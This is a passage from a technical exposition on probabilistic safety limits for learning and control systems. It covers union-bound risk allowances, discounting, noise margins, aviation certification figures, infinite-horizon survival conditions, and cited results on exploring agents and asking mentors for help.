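This also affects whether a suitable policy exists. Paternain and colleagues guarantee that one does if some policy has a probability of at most $\delta/(T+1)$ of *ever* leaving the safe set. With 1,000 steps and $\delta = 0.01$, that is one in 100,000 for the whole run, a thousand times stricter than the original limit. The condition is this strict because it has to cover policies that are unsafe for the entire run whenever they are unsafe at all. A policy that leaves the safe set in 1% of runs already satisfies the cap if an excursion never lasts longer than one step.

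#### The effect of discounting

Many learning algorithms use a *discount factor* $\gamma$ between 0 and 1, which multiplies whatever happens at step $t$ by $\gamma^t$. Discounting keeps the total finite in tasks without a fixed end. Paternain and colleagues therefore also consider a discounted version of the unsafe share,

$$\bar{u}_\gamma = (1-\gamma)\sum_{t=0}^{\infty}\gamma^t\,\Pr(s_t \notin \mathcal{S}_0),$$

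where the factor $1-\gamma$ makes the weights add up to 1. They prove that the policy meets the joint constraint up to step $T$ if

$$\bar{u}_\gamma \le \gamma^T(1-\gamma)\,\delta .$$

The proof starts by dividing both sides by $1-\gamma$, which leaves a weighted sum that is at most $\gamma^T\delta$. Dropping all terms after step $T$ can only make the sum smaller. Each remaining weight is at least $\gamma^T$, because the weights fall over time and step $T$ has the lowest. Replacing them all with $\gamma^T$ gives

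$$\gamma^T\sum_{t=0}^{T}\Pr(s_t \notin \mathcal{S}_0) \le \gamma^T\delta .$$

The factor $\gamma^T$ cancels, and the union bound does the rest. Because the proof discards everything after step $T$, the guarantee ends there too.

This threshold shrinks exponentially with the horizon. For $\gamma = 0.99$, $T = 1{,}000$ and $\delta = 0.01$, it is about 4.3 in a billion. Without discounting, it is about one in 100,000, roughly 2,300 times higher.

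Late accidents add very little to a discounted sum. With a discount factor of 0.99, an unsafe step at time 1,000 has a weight of $0.99^{1000}$, or about 0.00004, compared with 1 at the start. A cap low enough to rule out a 1% chance of an accident that late, about $4 \times 10^{-7}$, also prohibits almost any risk early on. A policy that is unsafe only at step 0, with a probability of one in a million, exceeds this cap even though its risk is 10,000 times below the 1% limit.

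Paternain and colleagues also note that discounting is equivalent to ending each run at a random time. With $\gamma = 0.99$, a run has a 1% chance of ending after each step and lasts about 100 steps on average. Only about one run in 23,000 reaches step 1,000. The discounted share therefore measures safety over runs of around 100 steps, and it needs a very large correction to guarantee anything about runs ten times as long.

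Leaving out the correction is dangerous. Suppose a designer requires only that $\bar{u}_\gamma \le 0.01$. A robot that falls at step $k$ and remains at the bottom has a discounted unsafe share of $\gamma^k$, which is 0.0099 when $\gamma = 0.99$ and $k = 459$. A policy that is certain to destroy the robot at step 459 of every mission would therefore meet the requirement.

A designer who can choose $\gamma$ to suit the horizon can avoid the exponential loss. The threshold $\gamma^T(1-\gamma)\delta$ is highest at $\gamma = T/(T+1)$, where it is about $\delta/(eT)$. For 1,000 steps, this gives a discount factor of about 0.999 and a threshold of 3.7 in a million, which is more than a third of the undiscounted threshold. However, a discount factor so close to 1 can make learning slower and noisier, so designers often prefer a lower one.

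Paternain and colleagues trained a simulated agent to cross a square area with five obstacles. They set $\gamma = 0.95$ and required a safety level of 0.999 for each obstacle. With these settings, the theorem would guarantee that level over 100 steps only if the discounted unsafe share were at most about 3 in ten million per obstacle. The trained agent avoided the obstacles in the sample paths they plotted, and they found it safer than required.

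### From allowances to safety margins

Whether an allowance of one in 100 million is hard to meet depends on the noise. Suppose a drone plans to fly past a wall at a distance $m$, but wind and sensor errors push it off course by a random amount with standard deviation $\sigma$. If the error follows a Gaussian distribution, the probability of being beyond the wall at a given step is at most $p$ when

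$$m \ge \sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(1-p).$$

Here $\Phi^{-1}$, the inverse of the cumulative Gaussian distribution, converts a probability into a number of standard deviations. Barbosa and Löfberg use this formula, which is exact for a single straight boundary.

Limiting the probability of an accident to 0.01 in a single step requires a margin of 2.3 standard deviations. Dividing 0.01 over 1,000 steps lowers the per-step allowance to $10^{-5}$ and raises the margin to 4.3, and dividing it over a million steps lowers the allowance to $10^{-8}$ and raises the margin to 5.6. If $\sigma$ is 10 cm, the drone needs to keep 23 cm from the wall for one step, 43 cm for 1,000 steps and 56 cm for a million. The last increase is only 13 cm for a flight 1,000 times longer because Gaussian tails fall so fast. For small allowances, the margin grows roughly with the square root of $\ln(T/\delta)$.

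The standard deviation $\sigma$ may also grow during the run. In an unstable system without feedback, each disturbance adds to the effect of earlier ones, so the predicted position becomes more uncertain over time. Barbosa and Löfberg point out that planning without feedback therefore produces increasingly conservative controls. If the controller corrects errors along the way, $\sigma$ can stay roughly constant, and only the multiplier grows.

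If the designer knows only the standard deviation of the noise and not its distribution, the required margin is much larger. By *Chebyshev's inequality*, an error exceeds $m$ in size with probability at most $\sigma^2/m^2$, whatever its distribution. Guaranteeing a probability of $p$ this way requires

$$m \ge \frac{\sigma}{\sqrt{p}} .$$

With $p = \delta/T$, the margin is $\sigma\sqrt{T/\delta}$. Koh and colleagues use Gauss's somewhat tighter bound, which assumes that the distribution has a single peak at zero. This multiplies the probability bound by 4/9 and the margin by 2/3, but the margin still grows with the square root of the horizon.

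| Horizon T, for δ = 0.01 | Allowance δ/T | Gaussian noise | Single-peaked noise (Gauss) | Any noise (Chebyshev) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10⁻² | 2.3σ | 6.7σ | 10σ |
| 1,000 | 10⁻⁵ | 4.3σ | 211σ | 316σ |
| 1,000,000 | 10⁻⁸ | 5.6σ | 6,667σ | 10,000σ |
| 1,000,000,000 | 10⁻¹¹ | 6.7σ | 210,819σ | 316,228σ |

For the drone with a $\sigma$ of 10 cm and a horizon of a million steps, the margin is 56 cm under Gaussian noise and a kilometre under Chebyshev's inequality. Chebyshev's margin is larger because it covers the worst distribution with the given standard deviation, and large deviations are usually rarer in real noise. Barbosa and Löfberg criticise a closely related bound as far too conservative when the noise is Gaussian.

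Some disturbances, however, have heavy tails. If the probability of an error larger than $x$ falls in proportion to $x^{-\alpha}$ for some fixed $\alpha$, the required margin grows in proportion to $(T/\delta)^{1/\alpha}$. With $\alpha = 3$, a drone that needs a margin of one metre for a single step would need ten metres for 1,000 steps and 100 metres for a million. In a narrow corridor, the task soon becomes impossible because the margin no longer fits.

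The choice of noise model therefore matters far more than the half percent lost in the union bound. A designer who assumes Gaussian noise would set the margin at 4.3 standard deviations to get an allowance of $10^{-5}$ per step. If the noise has a single peak but its shape is otherwise unknown, Gauss's bound guarantees only that the probability is below about 2.4% per step. Summed over 1,000 steps, that bound exceeds 1 and so guarantees nothing. Longer horizons make the problem worse because they push the margin further into the tail, where the designer has the fewest observations to check the model against.

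### Many copies and many kinds of failure

The union bound applies to any list of events, so a designer can use it to divide a limit over machines and types of accident as well as steps. If $n$ copies of a system each run for $T$ steps and can fail in $k$ different ways, an equal division gives each kind of failure an allowance of

$$\frac{\delta}{n\,k\,T}$$

per copy and step.

The owner of the inspection robot accepted the loss of one robot per hundred missions, which allows a risk of one in 100,000 per step. Suppose the owner instead wants at most a 1% chance of losing *any* robot in 1,000 missions. The allowed accident probability then falls to about one in 100,000 per mission and one in 100 million per step. The arithmetic is the same whether one robot flies the missions one after another or 1,000 robots fly them at once. Anyone who sets a limit therefore has to specify whether it applies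 to a mission, a robot or a fleet.

Robots that run the same policy may share the same flaws, so their accidents can come in clusters. For a given risk per robot, clustering makes it less likely that any accident happens, so the union bound remains valid. But clustering also means that the owner may lose many robots at once, and a limit on the probability of at least one accident does not restrict how many are lost.

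Paternain and colleagues' five obstacles are an example of dividing a limit over kinds of failure. A limit of 0.001 for each obstacle guarantees a probability of at most 0.005 of hitting any of them. Although the limits were equal, an obstacle close to the goal forced the agent into a long detour, while another in the middle of the area was easy to avoid. When Paternain and colleagues removed one obstacle at a time and retrained the agent, removing the one near the goal improved the reward most. A designer who cares only about the total probability could therefore gain reward by giving that obstacle a larger share of the 0.005.

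The allowed failure probability can also be divided over the updates made to the policy during training. Mestres and colleagues guarantee that their robot policies stay close to their safety constraint throughout $K$ updates with probability at least $1-K\bar\delta$, where $\bar\delta$ is the permitted probability that the guarantee fails at any one update. This is again a union bound. Dividing over more updates increases the number of training runs needed per update relatively little, because that number grows only with the logarithm of $1/\bar\delta$. Keeping the total failure probability at 0.05 over 1,000 updates instead of one raises it by a factor of less than 2.6.

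#### Civil aviation's one in a billion

The best-known example of such a division comes from airliner certification. In *System Design and Analysis* (2024), the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) advises manufacturers that a *catastrophic failure condition*, one that would kill several people and usually destroy the aircraft, should have an average probability on the order of one in a billion per flight hour or less.

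The figure dates from the certification of Concorde in the 1960s. The British aviation authority put the probability of a severe accident at about one per million flight hours and estimated that 10% of such accidents resulted from the design of aircraft systems. It concluded that all of Concorde's systems together should cause a severe accident less than once in ten million hours. To check this, engineers would have had to analyse every hazard and add up the probabilities, which the authority found somewhat impractical. Instead, it assumed that there were no more than 100 catastrophic failure conditions and divided the total equally among them:

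$$\frac{10^{-6} \times 0.1}{100} = 10^{-9} \text{ per flight hour.}$$

The division saves a lot of work because engineers can assess one failure condition without knowing the probabilities of the others. But it assumes a certain number of conditions, so an aircraft with 300 of them could meet the limit for each one and still have three times the intended total. The FAA may also accept a calculated probability of up to three in a billion as being "on the order of" one in a billion, which could have the same effect. The sum leaves out any kind of failure that nobody has thought of.

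One in a billion per hour is a rate, so it corresponds to an accident limit only for a given number of hours. At the intended total of one in ten million per hour, the probability of an accident reaches a limit of 0.01 after about 100,000 flight hours. If a manufacturer builds 1,000 airliners and each flies 50,000 hours, the fleet flies 50 million hours. Over that time, a single failure condition at one in a billion per hour has about a 5% chance of occurring. With 100 such conditions, the expected number of accidents is five, and the chance of at least one is over 99%.

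This matches the FAA's wording for a single condition, which should be so improbable that nobody anticipates it during the total operational life of all aircraft of that type. People may still anticipate that some catastrophic failure from the whole list will occur. The FAA states that its figures are not accident-rate goals or expectations. It considers them acceptable because aircraft designed with them and the accompanying rules have been safe enough in service.

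One of those rules is that no single failure may cause a catastrophe, whatever its calculated probability. Another is that a calculated probability below one in a billion is not enough if experience indicates that the failure can happen. Manufacturers therefore usually rely on backups, so that a catastrophe requires several failures at once. Engineers calculate the probability of that by multiplying the individual probabilities, which, unlike the union bound, requires the failures to be independent.

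Suppose two flight computers each have a 0.00003 probability of failing in a given hour. If they fail independently, the probability of losing both is 0.9 in a billion, which meets the target. But if one failure in a hundred has a cause that disables both computers, such as a fire or a shared programming error, the probability is at least 300 in a billion. The FAA therefore recommends separate studies to check whether failures assumed to be independent could have a common cause, such as equipment installed too close together, an external event like a bird strike, or an error in design or maintenance.

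## Whether an accident must happen eventually, and what limit to set when operation has no end

The per-step allowance shrinks towards zero as the horizon grows. Many machines that run forever must eventually have an accident, but not all, because this depends on a further condition. Designers of open-ended systems need to check this condition, because it determines whether they can achieve any limit below 1.

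### The argument and its missing condition

Suppose the hazard never falls below some fixed number $p > 0$. As with the hazard floor $h_{\min}$ earlier, the survival probability $S_T$ is then at most $(1-p)^T$, which tends to zero as $T$ grows, so an accident is certain. The average wait is also limited. Let $\tau$ be the step at which the accident happens. The agent reaches step $T+1$ only if it has survived step $T$, so the mean of $\tau$ is the sum of the survival probabilities:

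$$\mathbb{E}[\tau] = \sum_{T=0}^{\infty} S_T \le \sum_{T=0}^{\infty}(1-p)^T = \frac{1}{p}.$$

With a hazard of at least one in 100,000, a robot that makes ten decisions per second lasts less than three hours on average.

The saying assumes only that an accident is possible at every step, which means that every hazard is above zero. But hazards can all be above zero and still shrink so fast that they never add up to much. Survival forever has positive probability exactly when every hazard is below 1 and the hazards have a finite sum:

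$$\lim_{T\to\infty} S_T > 0 \quad\Longleftrightarrow\quad h_t < 1 \text{ for every } t \;\text{ and }\; \sum_{t=1}^{\infty} h_t < \infty .$$

An infinite sum of hazards makes an accident certain because $1-h \le e^{-h}$ for any $h$. Multiplying these inequalities gives $S_T \le e^{-(h_1+\dots+h_T)}$, which tends to zero if the sum grows without limit. If the sum is finite, the hazards after some step add up to less than one half. By the union bound, an agent that reaches this step has at least an even chance of never having an accident. The agent has a positive chance of reaching it because only finitely many hazards come before it and all are below 1.

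The table compares three agents that all start with a hazard of 0.01.

| Hazard at step t | Survives 1,000 steps | Survives a million | Survives a billion | Survives forever |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.004% | practically 0 | practically 0 | 0 |
| 0.01/t | 92.8% | 86.6% | 80.8% | 0 |
| 0.01/t² | 98.4% | 98.4% | 98.4% | 98.4% |

If the hazard at step $t$ is $0.01/t$, an accident is certain eventually, but it can take extremely long. The first million hazards add up to only 0.144, and the survival probability falls to one half after about $7 \times 10^{29}$ steps, or about two billion trillion years at ten decisions per second. The mean waiting time is infinite because the survival probabilities fall too slowly to have a finite sum. If the hazard is instead $0.01/t^2$, all the hazards add up to about 0.016. Most agents then never have an accident, even though one is possible at every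 step.

A hazard can shrink without anyone planning it. Consider a gambler who starts with 10 units, bets one unit at a time and wins each bet with probability 0.6. Let $r$ be the probability that a gambler with a single unit ever goes broke. Either the first bet loses, or it wins and the gambler later has to lose two units, one after the other:

$$r = 0.4 + 0.6\,r^2 .$$

The solutions are 1 and 2/3, and 2/3 is the correct one because the gambler wins more than he loses on average. To go broke from 10 units, he has to lose a net unit ten times, which has probability $(2/3)^{10} \approx 0.017$. He therefore has a 98.3% chance of playing forever, even though a losing streak could ruin him at any stage. After 100 bets he has about 30 units on average, and with 30 units his chance of ever going broke is about one in 190,000.

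This changes if the gambler spends everything he has above 20 units. He is then never more than 20 losses from ruin, and the probability of 20 losses in a row is about one in 91 million. His risk of ruin in every 20 bets never falls below that, so he will certainly go broke eventually.

### Surviving forever in a limited space

An agent in a model with a finite number of states resembles the gambler with the spending habit. It can survive forever with positive probability only if it can reach a set of states where it can stay without any risk.

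Suppose there is no such set. Then, whatever the agent does, it has a positive probability of an accident within the next $n$ steps, where $n$ is the number of safe states. With finitely many states and actions, the smallest of these probabilities is some $\varepsilon > 0$. The chance of surviving $k$ blocks of $n$ steps is therefore at most $(1-\varepsilon)^k$, which tends to zero. If a risk-free set exists but the agent cannot get to it, the same argument applies to the states the agent can reach.

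For the inspection robot, the risk-free set might be a depot at the end of the bridge, and operating carefully on the bridge is no substitute for reaching the depot.

Similar results hold for positions and speeds that vary continuously. *Characterization and computation of infinite horizon specifications over Markov processes* (2012) calls a set *absorbing* if a process that starts anywhere in it stays there at the next step with probability 1. According to a theorem in the survey *Automated Verification and Synthesis of Stochastic Hybrid Systems* (2021), the probability of staying forever in a compact (closed and bounded) safe set is zero from every starting point if and only if the set contains no absorbing set. The theorem does not apply to the original gambler because his wealth has no upper bound.

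Wu, Ong and Xue (2026), in *PAC Infinite-Time Safety Guarantees for Stochastic Systems with Unknown Probabilistic Distributions*, prove a stronger version for systems with continuous dynamics and independent disturbances from a known, bounded range. They assume that the disturbance has a positive probability of falling arbitrarily close to any value in this range. Under these conditions, the system has a positive probability of surviving forever from some starting state if and only if the safe set contains a *robust invariant set*, which no permitted disturbance can push the system out of. The system has to reach the invariant set within a finite time without an accident, and after that it stays there. An accident can happen only before the system reaches the set, so a designer can use an ordinary finite horizon for that period.

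Whether an invariant set exists depends only on how large the disturbances can be, not on how often they happen. Suppose a small drone aims for the middle of a corridor one metre wide at each step, and an independent random error shifts it sideways. The drone never touches a wall if errors never exceed 40 cm, but if they can reach 60 cm, it is certain to hit one eventually, even if almost every error is below 10 cm.

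Gaussian noise has no largest value, so if its standard deviation stays constant, a collision is eventually certain in a corridor of any width. With a standard deviation of 10 cm, the drone hits a wall with probability $5.7 \times 10^{-7}$ per step and flies for about two days on average before a collision. Widening the corridor to two metres raises that average to about 200 trillion years. A collision is still certain eventually, but it is a practical concern only in the narrower corridor.

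The answer for an infinite horizon therefore depends on extremely rare disturbances, which no one can measure. Cutting off the Gaussian distribution at 40 cm changes the probability of surviving forever in the one-metre corridor from 0 to 1, but it changes the probability of any event in a single step by less than one in 10,000. *Characterization and computation of infinite horizon specifications over Markov processes* warns that, in general, a bound on an approximate model's error in one step does not extend to an infinite horizon. An error of $10^{-12}$ per step adds up to at most one in a million over a million steps, but the total error has no useful bound over an endless run.

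### An endless constraint with unbounded noise

Bounded noise is not the only way to meet a limit over an infinite horizon. Cordiano, He and De Schutter, in *Learning-Based Stochastic Optimal Control with Infinite-Horizon Probabilistic Constraints*, state the condition in terms of the first accident. Let $q_t$ be the probability that the first accident happens at step $t$. Only one step can be the first, so these probabilities add up exactly to the probability of ever having an accident. An endless joint chance constraint with limit $\delta$ is therefore feasible if and only if some policy achieves

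$$\sum_{t=1}^{\infty} q_t \le \delta .$$

They conclude that $q_t$ has to fall to zero fast enough. This is correct, but $q_t$ falls to zero under every policy, so its fall doesn't show that an agent is becoming safer. With a constant hazard of 0.01, $q_t$ is $0.01 \times 0.99^{t-1}$, which shrinks exponentially, yet these probabilities sum to 1 and an accident is certain. They shrink only because fewer agents remain that have not yet had an accident. To find out whether an agent is becoming safer, a designer should look at the hazard, which is the probability of an accident at step $t$ given that none has happened before.

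Cordiano and colleagues' example is a system that a controller steers towards a target at the origin. Its average squared distance from the target shrinks by a constant factor:

$$\mathbb{E}\big[\lVert x_t\rVert^2\big] \le c\,\rho^t\,\lVert x_0\rVert^2, \qquad 0 \le \rho < 1 .$$

Suppose the system is safe as long as its squared distance stays below $a$. By Markov's inequality, the probability of being unsafe at step $t$ is at most $c\rho^t\lVert x_0\rVert^2/a$. Summing over all steps gives a sufficient condition for meeting the limit:

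$$\frac{c\,\lVert x_0\rVert^2}{a(1-\rho)} \le \delta .$$

For $c = 1$, $\rho = 0.9$, $a = 1$ and $\delta = 0.01$, the system must start within about 0.032 of the target, while the edge of the safe region is 1 away. The condition is conservative because it relies on both Markov's inequality and the union bound, but it sets a valid limit for all time without requiring the noise to be bounded.

The example works because the noise fades. Cordiano and colleagues mention noise proportional to the system's distance from the target and noise whose variance decreases over time. In the proportional case, a system that is exactly on target stays there, so the target is an absorbing set and the example agrees with the earlier theorems. Wind does not usually behave like this, because a gust pushes a drone just as hard when it is on course. Their numerical test uses bounded noise. A vehicle moves 0.8 units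 per step and noise pushes it by at most 0.3 units in each direction, so it can stay near its goal, three units from the obstacle, without any risk.

#### A proof of perfect safety that failed

Some control methods are claimed to keep a noisy system safe forever with probability 1, or $\delta = 0$. *Control Barrier Functions for Stochastic Systems* (2020) contains a theorem of this kind. The theorem uses a *barrier function* $b(x)$, which is positive inside the safe region and zero at its edge. The controller must keep the expected rate of change of $b$ at or above $-b$. Without noise, this works because the system has to slow down as it approaches the edge and never crosses it.

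*Almost-Sure Safety Guarantees of Stochastic Zero-Control Barrier Functions Do Not Hold* (So, Clark and Fan, 2023) shows that the theorem is false. The counterexample is *Brownian motion*, a continuous random walk with no preferred direction. Let the safe region be $x \ge 0$ and $b(x) = x$. The expected rate of change is zero, which is more than $-x$ everywhere inside the region, so the condition holds. But the walk is certain to cross zero eventually. If it starts at 1 and its variance grows by 1 per second, the probability that it has crossed is 32% after one second and 92% after 100 seconds. Its hazard rate eventually behaves like $1/(2t)$, which shrinks too slowly for its total over time to be finite.

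The faulty proof moves through time from one crossing of a chosen level to the next, on the assumption that these steps eventually cover all time. But when Brownian motion reaches a level, it crosses that level infinitely often in any interval starting at that moment, however short. All the crossing times in the proof therefore coincide, and the steps never move past the first crossing. Five later papers listed by So and colleagues had relied on the guarantee.

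They also prove a corrected condition, which adds a term that grows like the variance of the noise divided by $b$, so the controller has to push harder as the system nears the edge. The system never reaches the edge if the push, relative to the variance, grows like $\gamma/b$ with $\gamma \ge 1/2$, or faster. If it grows only like $1/\sqrt{b}$, the system can still reach the edge, even though the push grows without limit.

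Real motors have a maximum thrust, so they cannot satisfy this condition while the noise near the edge stays constant. A limit above zero is easier to meet. If a drone starts at distance $x_0$ from a wall, has open space behind it and always drifts away from the wall at speed $\mu$, the probability that it ever hits the wall is $e^{-2\mu x_0/\sigma^2}$, where $\sigma^2$ is the variance added per second. This is the continuous version of the example of the gambler who wins 60% of bets. The probability is at most 0.01 whenever $\mu x_0/\sigma^2$ is at least 2.3, which requires only a moderate push. In a closed corridor, the drone eventually runs out of room to retreat, and a collision is again certain.

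### Agents that try everything

The cases so far concern accidents caused by noise. An agent that learns can also cause accidents by trying actions to see what they do. Suppose that, wherever the inspection robot stands, one of its four actions would throw it off the bridge. At step $t$ it explores with probability $\varepsilon_t$, picking one of the four at random, so its hazard is at least $\varepsilon_t/4$. To have any chance of surviving forever, the robot needs exploration probabilities with a finite sum, but then it will stop exploring at some point, so it cannot also keep trying every action forever.

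Cohen, Catt and Hutter (2020), in *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent*, prove a much more general result of this kind for *asymptotically optimal* agents. In every environment whose probabilities a computer program can calculate, such an agent's expected future reward approaches the best still achievable from its current situation. This requirement sounds modest because past mistakes don't count against the agent. An agent at the bottom of a river meets it if no available action would earn more reward.

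The theorem also assumes that the true environment contains no "heaven", meaning no way for the agent to obtain near-maximal reward forever. Under these assumptions, any given event will, with probability 1, either happen or become inaccessible to the agent. If the event is the agent's destruction, the agent will either be destroyed or, as Cohen and colleagues put it, incapacitated.

The proof first shows that the agent must try every computable course of action infinitely often in any recognisable situation that keeps recurring. Suppose it stopped trying some course of action after 50 attempts. There is a computable environment that is identical to the true one for the first 50 attempts but gives maximal reward forever after the 51st. The agent has seen nothing that rules this environment out. If the agent is in that environment and never makes the 51st attempt, it falls short of the optimum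 forever, so it would not be optimal in every environment.

Cohen and colleagues call destruction accessible if situations keep recurring in which some course of action would destroy the agent with probability at least $\varepsilon$. By the argument at the start of this section, an agent that attempts such a course of action $n$ separate times survives with probability at most $(1-\varepsilon)^n$, which tends to zero as $n$ grows. Only these attempts need to carry a risk of at least $\varepsilon$, so the number of safe steps between them makes no difference.

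The theorem is slightly weaker for agents that are optimal only on average over time. Either the event happens, or the opportunities for it stop making up a fixed share of all steps. Cohen and colleagues add that the results apply to all existing asymptotically optimal designs even without the assumption about heaven.

The theorem does not give a time by which the agent will be destroyed, and "incapacitated" covers harmless cases. Cohen and colleagues concede that nobody would call a chess program incapacitated because it cannot destroy itself. They argue that the word fits an advanced agent in the real world because such an agent would have to lose much of its ability before it could no longer reach any dangerous situation. An inspection robot behind a locked depot door would count as incapacitated. If the door is open, destruction is still accessible, and the theorem implies that an asymptotically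 optimal robot will not choose to stay inside.

A designer can avoid the result by not requiring the agent to be optimal in every environment. Cohen and colleagues describe a Bayesian agent, which weighs possible environments by their probability. One action always gives a reward of 0.5. The other gives nothing at first but might give 1 from some unknown time onwards. If the agent tries the second action at step 100 and gets nothing, it estimates a probability of about 1% that the action will ever give a reward. Another attempt is then worth at most 0.455 on average, so the agent keeps choosing the first action and never explores again. It may miss a better reward forever, but this caution would keep it alive if the second action were deadly.

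Alternatively, the agent can leave exploration to a mentor. Cohen and colleagues' agent *Mentee* eventually performs at least as well as its mentor and asks for help less and less often, but its safety while exploring depends on the mentor's. *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help* (Plaut, Zhu and Russell, 2024) shows that, in general, a learner either asks for help constantly or is nearly certain to cause a catastrophe. But if the mentor's behaviour belongs to a class that is learnable when mistakes are harmless, the paper's algorithm approaches the mentor's performance while the share of rounds in which it asks for help falls to zero.

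A related paper, *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (2025), stresses that the total chance of catastrophe should go to zero, not only the average per round. For example, if the hazard at step $t$ is $0.01/t$, its average over the first million steps is about one in seven million and keeps falling, but an accident is still certain to happen eventually.

### Setting a limit for an open-ended system

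Nobody can use a guarantee for infinite time, since every machine wears out or becomes obsolete, but the designer does not know when operation will end. One solution is to set a *service life*. A robot that makes ten decisions per second for eight hours a day, 250 days a year, takes 360 million steps in five years. With an accident limit of 0.01 for that period, the average step may carry a risk of about 2.8 in 100 billion. The owner has a single number to check and knows when to retire the robot. A service life also suits machines whose hazard rises with wear, because the limit does not have to cover their last and most dangerous years. However, the guarantee does not apply if the owner keeps the robot running after the five years are over.

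#### A limit on the rate

Huang, Huang and colleagues (2021), in *Planning on a (Risk) Budget*, define an *interval risk bound*, which lets the permitted probability grow with time:

$$\Pr(\text{accident by step } T) \le \rho_0 + rT .$$

Here $\rho_0$ is a fixed amount of risk and $r$ is the additional risk per step, which Huang and colleagues write as $\delta$. This is a joint chance constraint with limit $\rho_0$ when $r = 0$, and a pure rate, like the figures per flight hour in aviation, when $\rho_0 = 0$.

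A rate can be set without knowing how long the system will run, and it is easy to compare with existing practice. In one experiment, Huang and colleagues limited the risk of a single truck manoeuvre to one in a million. They estimate that this corresponds to about one collision per year of operation, similar to the record of human drivers in trailer yards.

But it does not limit the total risk, because the bound reaches 1 at $T = (1-\rho_0)/r$ and has no effect from then on. Huang and colleagues ran their planner on a real truck among simulated obstacles with $\rho_0 = 10^{-5}$ and $r = 10^{-6}$, updating the plan 20 times per second. If each update counts as a step, the bound reaches 1 after about 14 hours.

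Unused risk can also build up. Their planner keeps a budget that starts at $\rho_0$, grows by $r$ at each step and shrinks by the risk of each action. With $r = 10^{-6}$, a truck that takes no risk for 10,000 steps adds 0.01 to its budget, and it can use all of this on one dangerous turn without violating the bound. A designer can prevent this by capping the budget.

#### An allowance that shrinks

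To keep the total below $\delta$ forever, the designer can give each step a smaller allowance than the last. A common choice is

$$\delta_t = \frac{6\,\delta}{\pi^2 t^2},$$

because the sum of $1/t^2$ over all steps is $\pi^2/6$, so the allowances add up to exactly $\delta$. By the union bound, the accident probability never exceeds $\delta$, however long the system runs, and nobody has to choose a horizon in advance.

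The drawback is that the division is extremely uneven. The first step gets 61% of the limit, and the first 61 steps together get 99%. With $\delta = 0.01$, the allowance falls from 0.006 at the first step to 6 in a billion at step 1,000 and 6 in a million billion at step one million, and few machines can become safer that quickly.

A drone in open air could try to do so by keeping further and further from a wall. If its position error is Gaussian with a standard deviation of 10 cm, the required margin is 25 cm at the first step, 57 cm at step 1,000 and 77 cm at step one million. The margin grows this slowly only if the error is still Gaussian that far into the tail of its distribution.

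Shrinking allowances are more useful for dividing the probability that a statistical guarantee fails among an unlimited number of tests or policy updates, because a smaller allowance typically requires relatively few extra samples. For physical risk, a coarser division may be more practical. The owner could allow half of the limit $\delta$ in the first year, a quarter in the second, an eighth in the third and so on, so that the sum never exceeds $\delta$.

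#### A move to a risk-free state

If a system's hazard while operating can't fall below some fixed level above zero, the system must stop operating and move to a risk-free state before its total accident probability reaches the limit. Of these options, only this one allows a constant operating hazard and still limits the total risk for all time.

Reaching the risk-free state is itself risky, so the designer has to reserve part of the risk budget for it. If the budget allows the inspection robot 100 steps on the bridge and the walk back to the depot takes 20, the robot has to turn round after 80. The planner by Huang and colleagues makes a similar reservation at every step. It adds the risk of the next action to the risk of an emergency stop afterwards, and it stops the truck if no plan fits the remaining budget.

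Such a plan also needs a state that is free of risk. Huang and colleagues define a stationary truck as safe, even though another vehicle could drive into it. This definition may be sensible for assigning blame, but the probability of a crash is still above zero. An aircraft in flight has no equivalent of stopping. If a depot has a small remaining hazard, the probability of an accident will eventually exceed any limit below 1, although this may take far longer than anyone plans to keep the robot.

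### Renewing the limit by mistake

A limit of 1% per mission is a reasonable choice if the owner really means each mission. It is an error to treat it as a limit on the robot's whole career. Over 100 missions at 1% each, the probability of at least one accident is

$$1 - 0.99^{100} \approx 0.63 .$$

The same error can occur in a planner. Many controllers plan several steps ahead, carry out only the first step and then make a new plan from the resulting state. Engineers call this *receding-horizon control*. If every new plan is allowed an accident probability of $\delta$, all of that probability can fall on the first step, and the next plan is allowed $\delta$ again. Every plan obeys the limit, but the hazard can be $\delta$ at every step, so the overall accident probability has no limit below 1. With $\delta = 0.01$, it can reach 63% after 100 steps.

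Huang and colleagues show that a seemingly more careful rule, which limits each plan's risk in proportion to its length, has the same flaw. If the whole run has $T$ steps and a risk limit of $\delta$, and each plan looks $N$ steps ahead, the rule allows each plan a risk of $\delta N/T$. But all of a plan's risk can fall on the one step that the controller carries out, so the risks over the run can add up to $\delta N$. With $\delta = 0.01$, $N = 20$ and $T = 1{,}000$, each plan may carry a risk of 0.0002, and the accident probability for the run can reach 18%.

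Their example is a racing car that approaches two sharp curves with a limit of 0.1 on the total probability of a crash. The car has a 10% chance of crashing if it takes the first curve at 100 mph or the second at 90 mph, and no chance of crashing on either at 70 mph. The controller initially plans to take the first curve at 100 and the second at 70, which gives a crash probability of 0.1. If the car gets through the first curve, the controller plans again with a new limit of 0.1 and takes the second curve at 90. The total probability of a crash is then $0.1 + 0.9 \times 0.1 = 0.19$.

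Surviving a risk does not refund it. If the survival probability up to step $t$ was $S_t$, the agent may accept at most the following accident probability for the rest of the run:

$$1 - \frac{1-\delta}{S_t} .$$

For the racing car after the first curve, $S_t$ is 0.9 and $\delta$ is 0.1, so no allowance is left and the car has to slow down. For a robot that has already used half of its limit of 0.01, $S_t$ is 0.995 and the remaining allowance is 0.00503. This is slightly more than 0.005 because the robot will face the remaining risk only in the runs where it has survived so far.

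An experiment may not reveal the error. Huang and colleagues simulated a truck at a junction 1,000 times with a limit of 0.01. A controller that renewed its limit at every step collided in only 0.1% of runs, while their budget method collided in 1.0%. The renewing controller was safe because the scenario contained only one risky event and because the controller's forecasts were overcautious, ignoring everything it would observe later. A second renewing controller with more optimistic forecasts collided in 1.5% of runs, which Huang and colleagues count as a violation. This is weak evidence of a violation, since a controller with a true rate of exactly 1% would have 15 or more collisions in about 8% of such experiments. The racing car example is stronger evidence against renewal, because the excess over the limit follows from the rule itself and does not depend on a sample.

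## Computing a policy when the dynamics are known

A designer who knows the transition probabilities can calculate a policy's accident probability before the agent acts. It is harder to find the policy that earns the most reward while staying within the limit. Even the optimal policy may have the agent behave in ways the designer would reject, such as crashing on purpose.

### Twenty deliveries and five shortcuts

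A robot makes 20 deliveries a day. For each one it can take a long road, where it cannot be destroyed, or a shortcut, where it has a 0.002 chance of being destroyed. The limit on the probability of a fatal accident during the day is $\delta = 0.01$.

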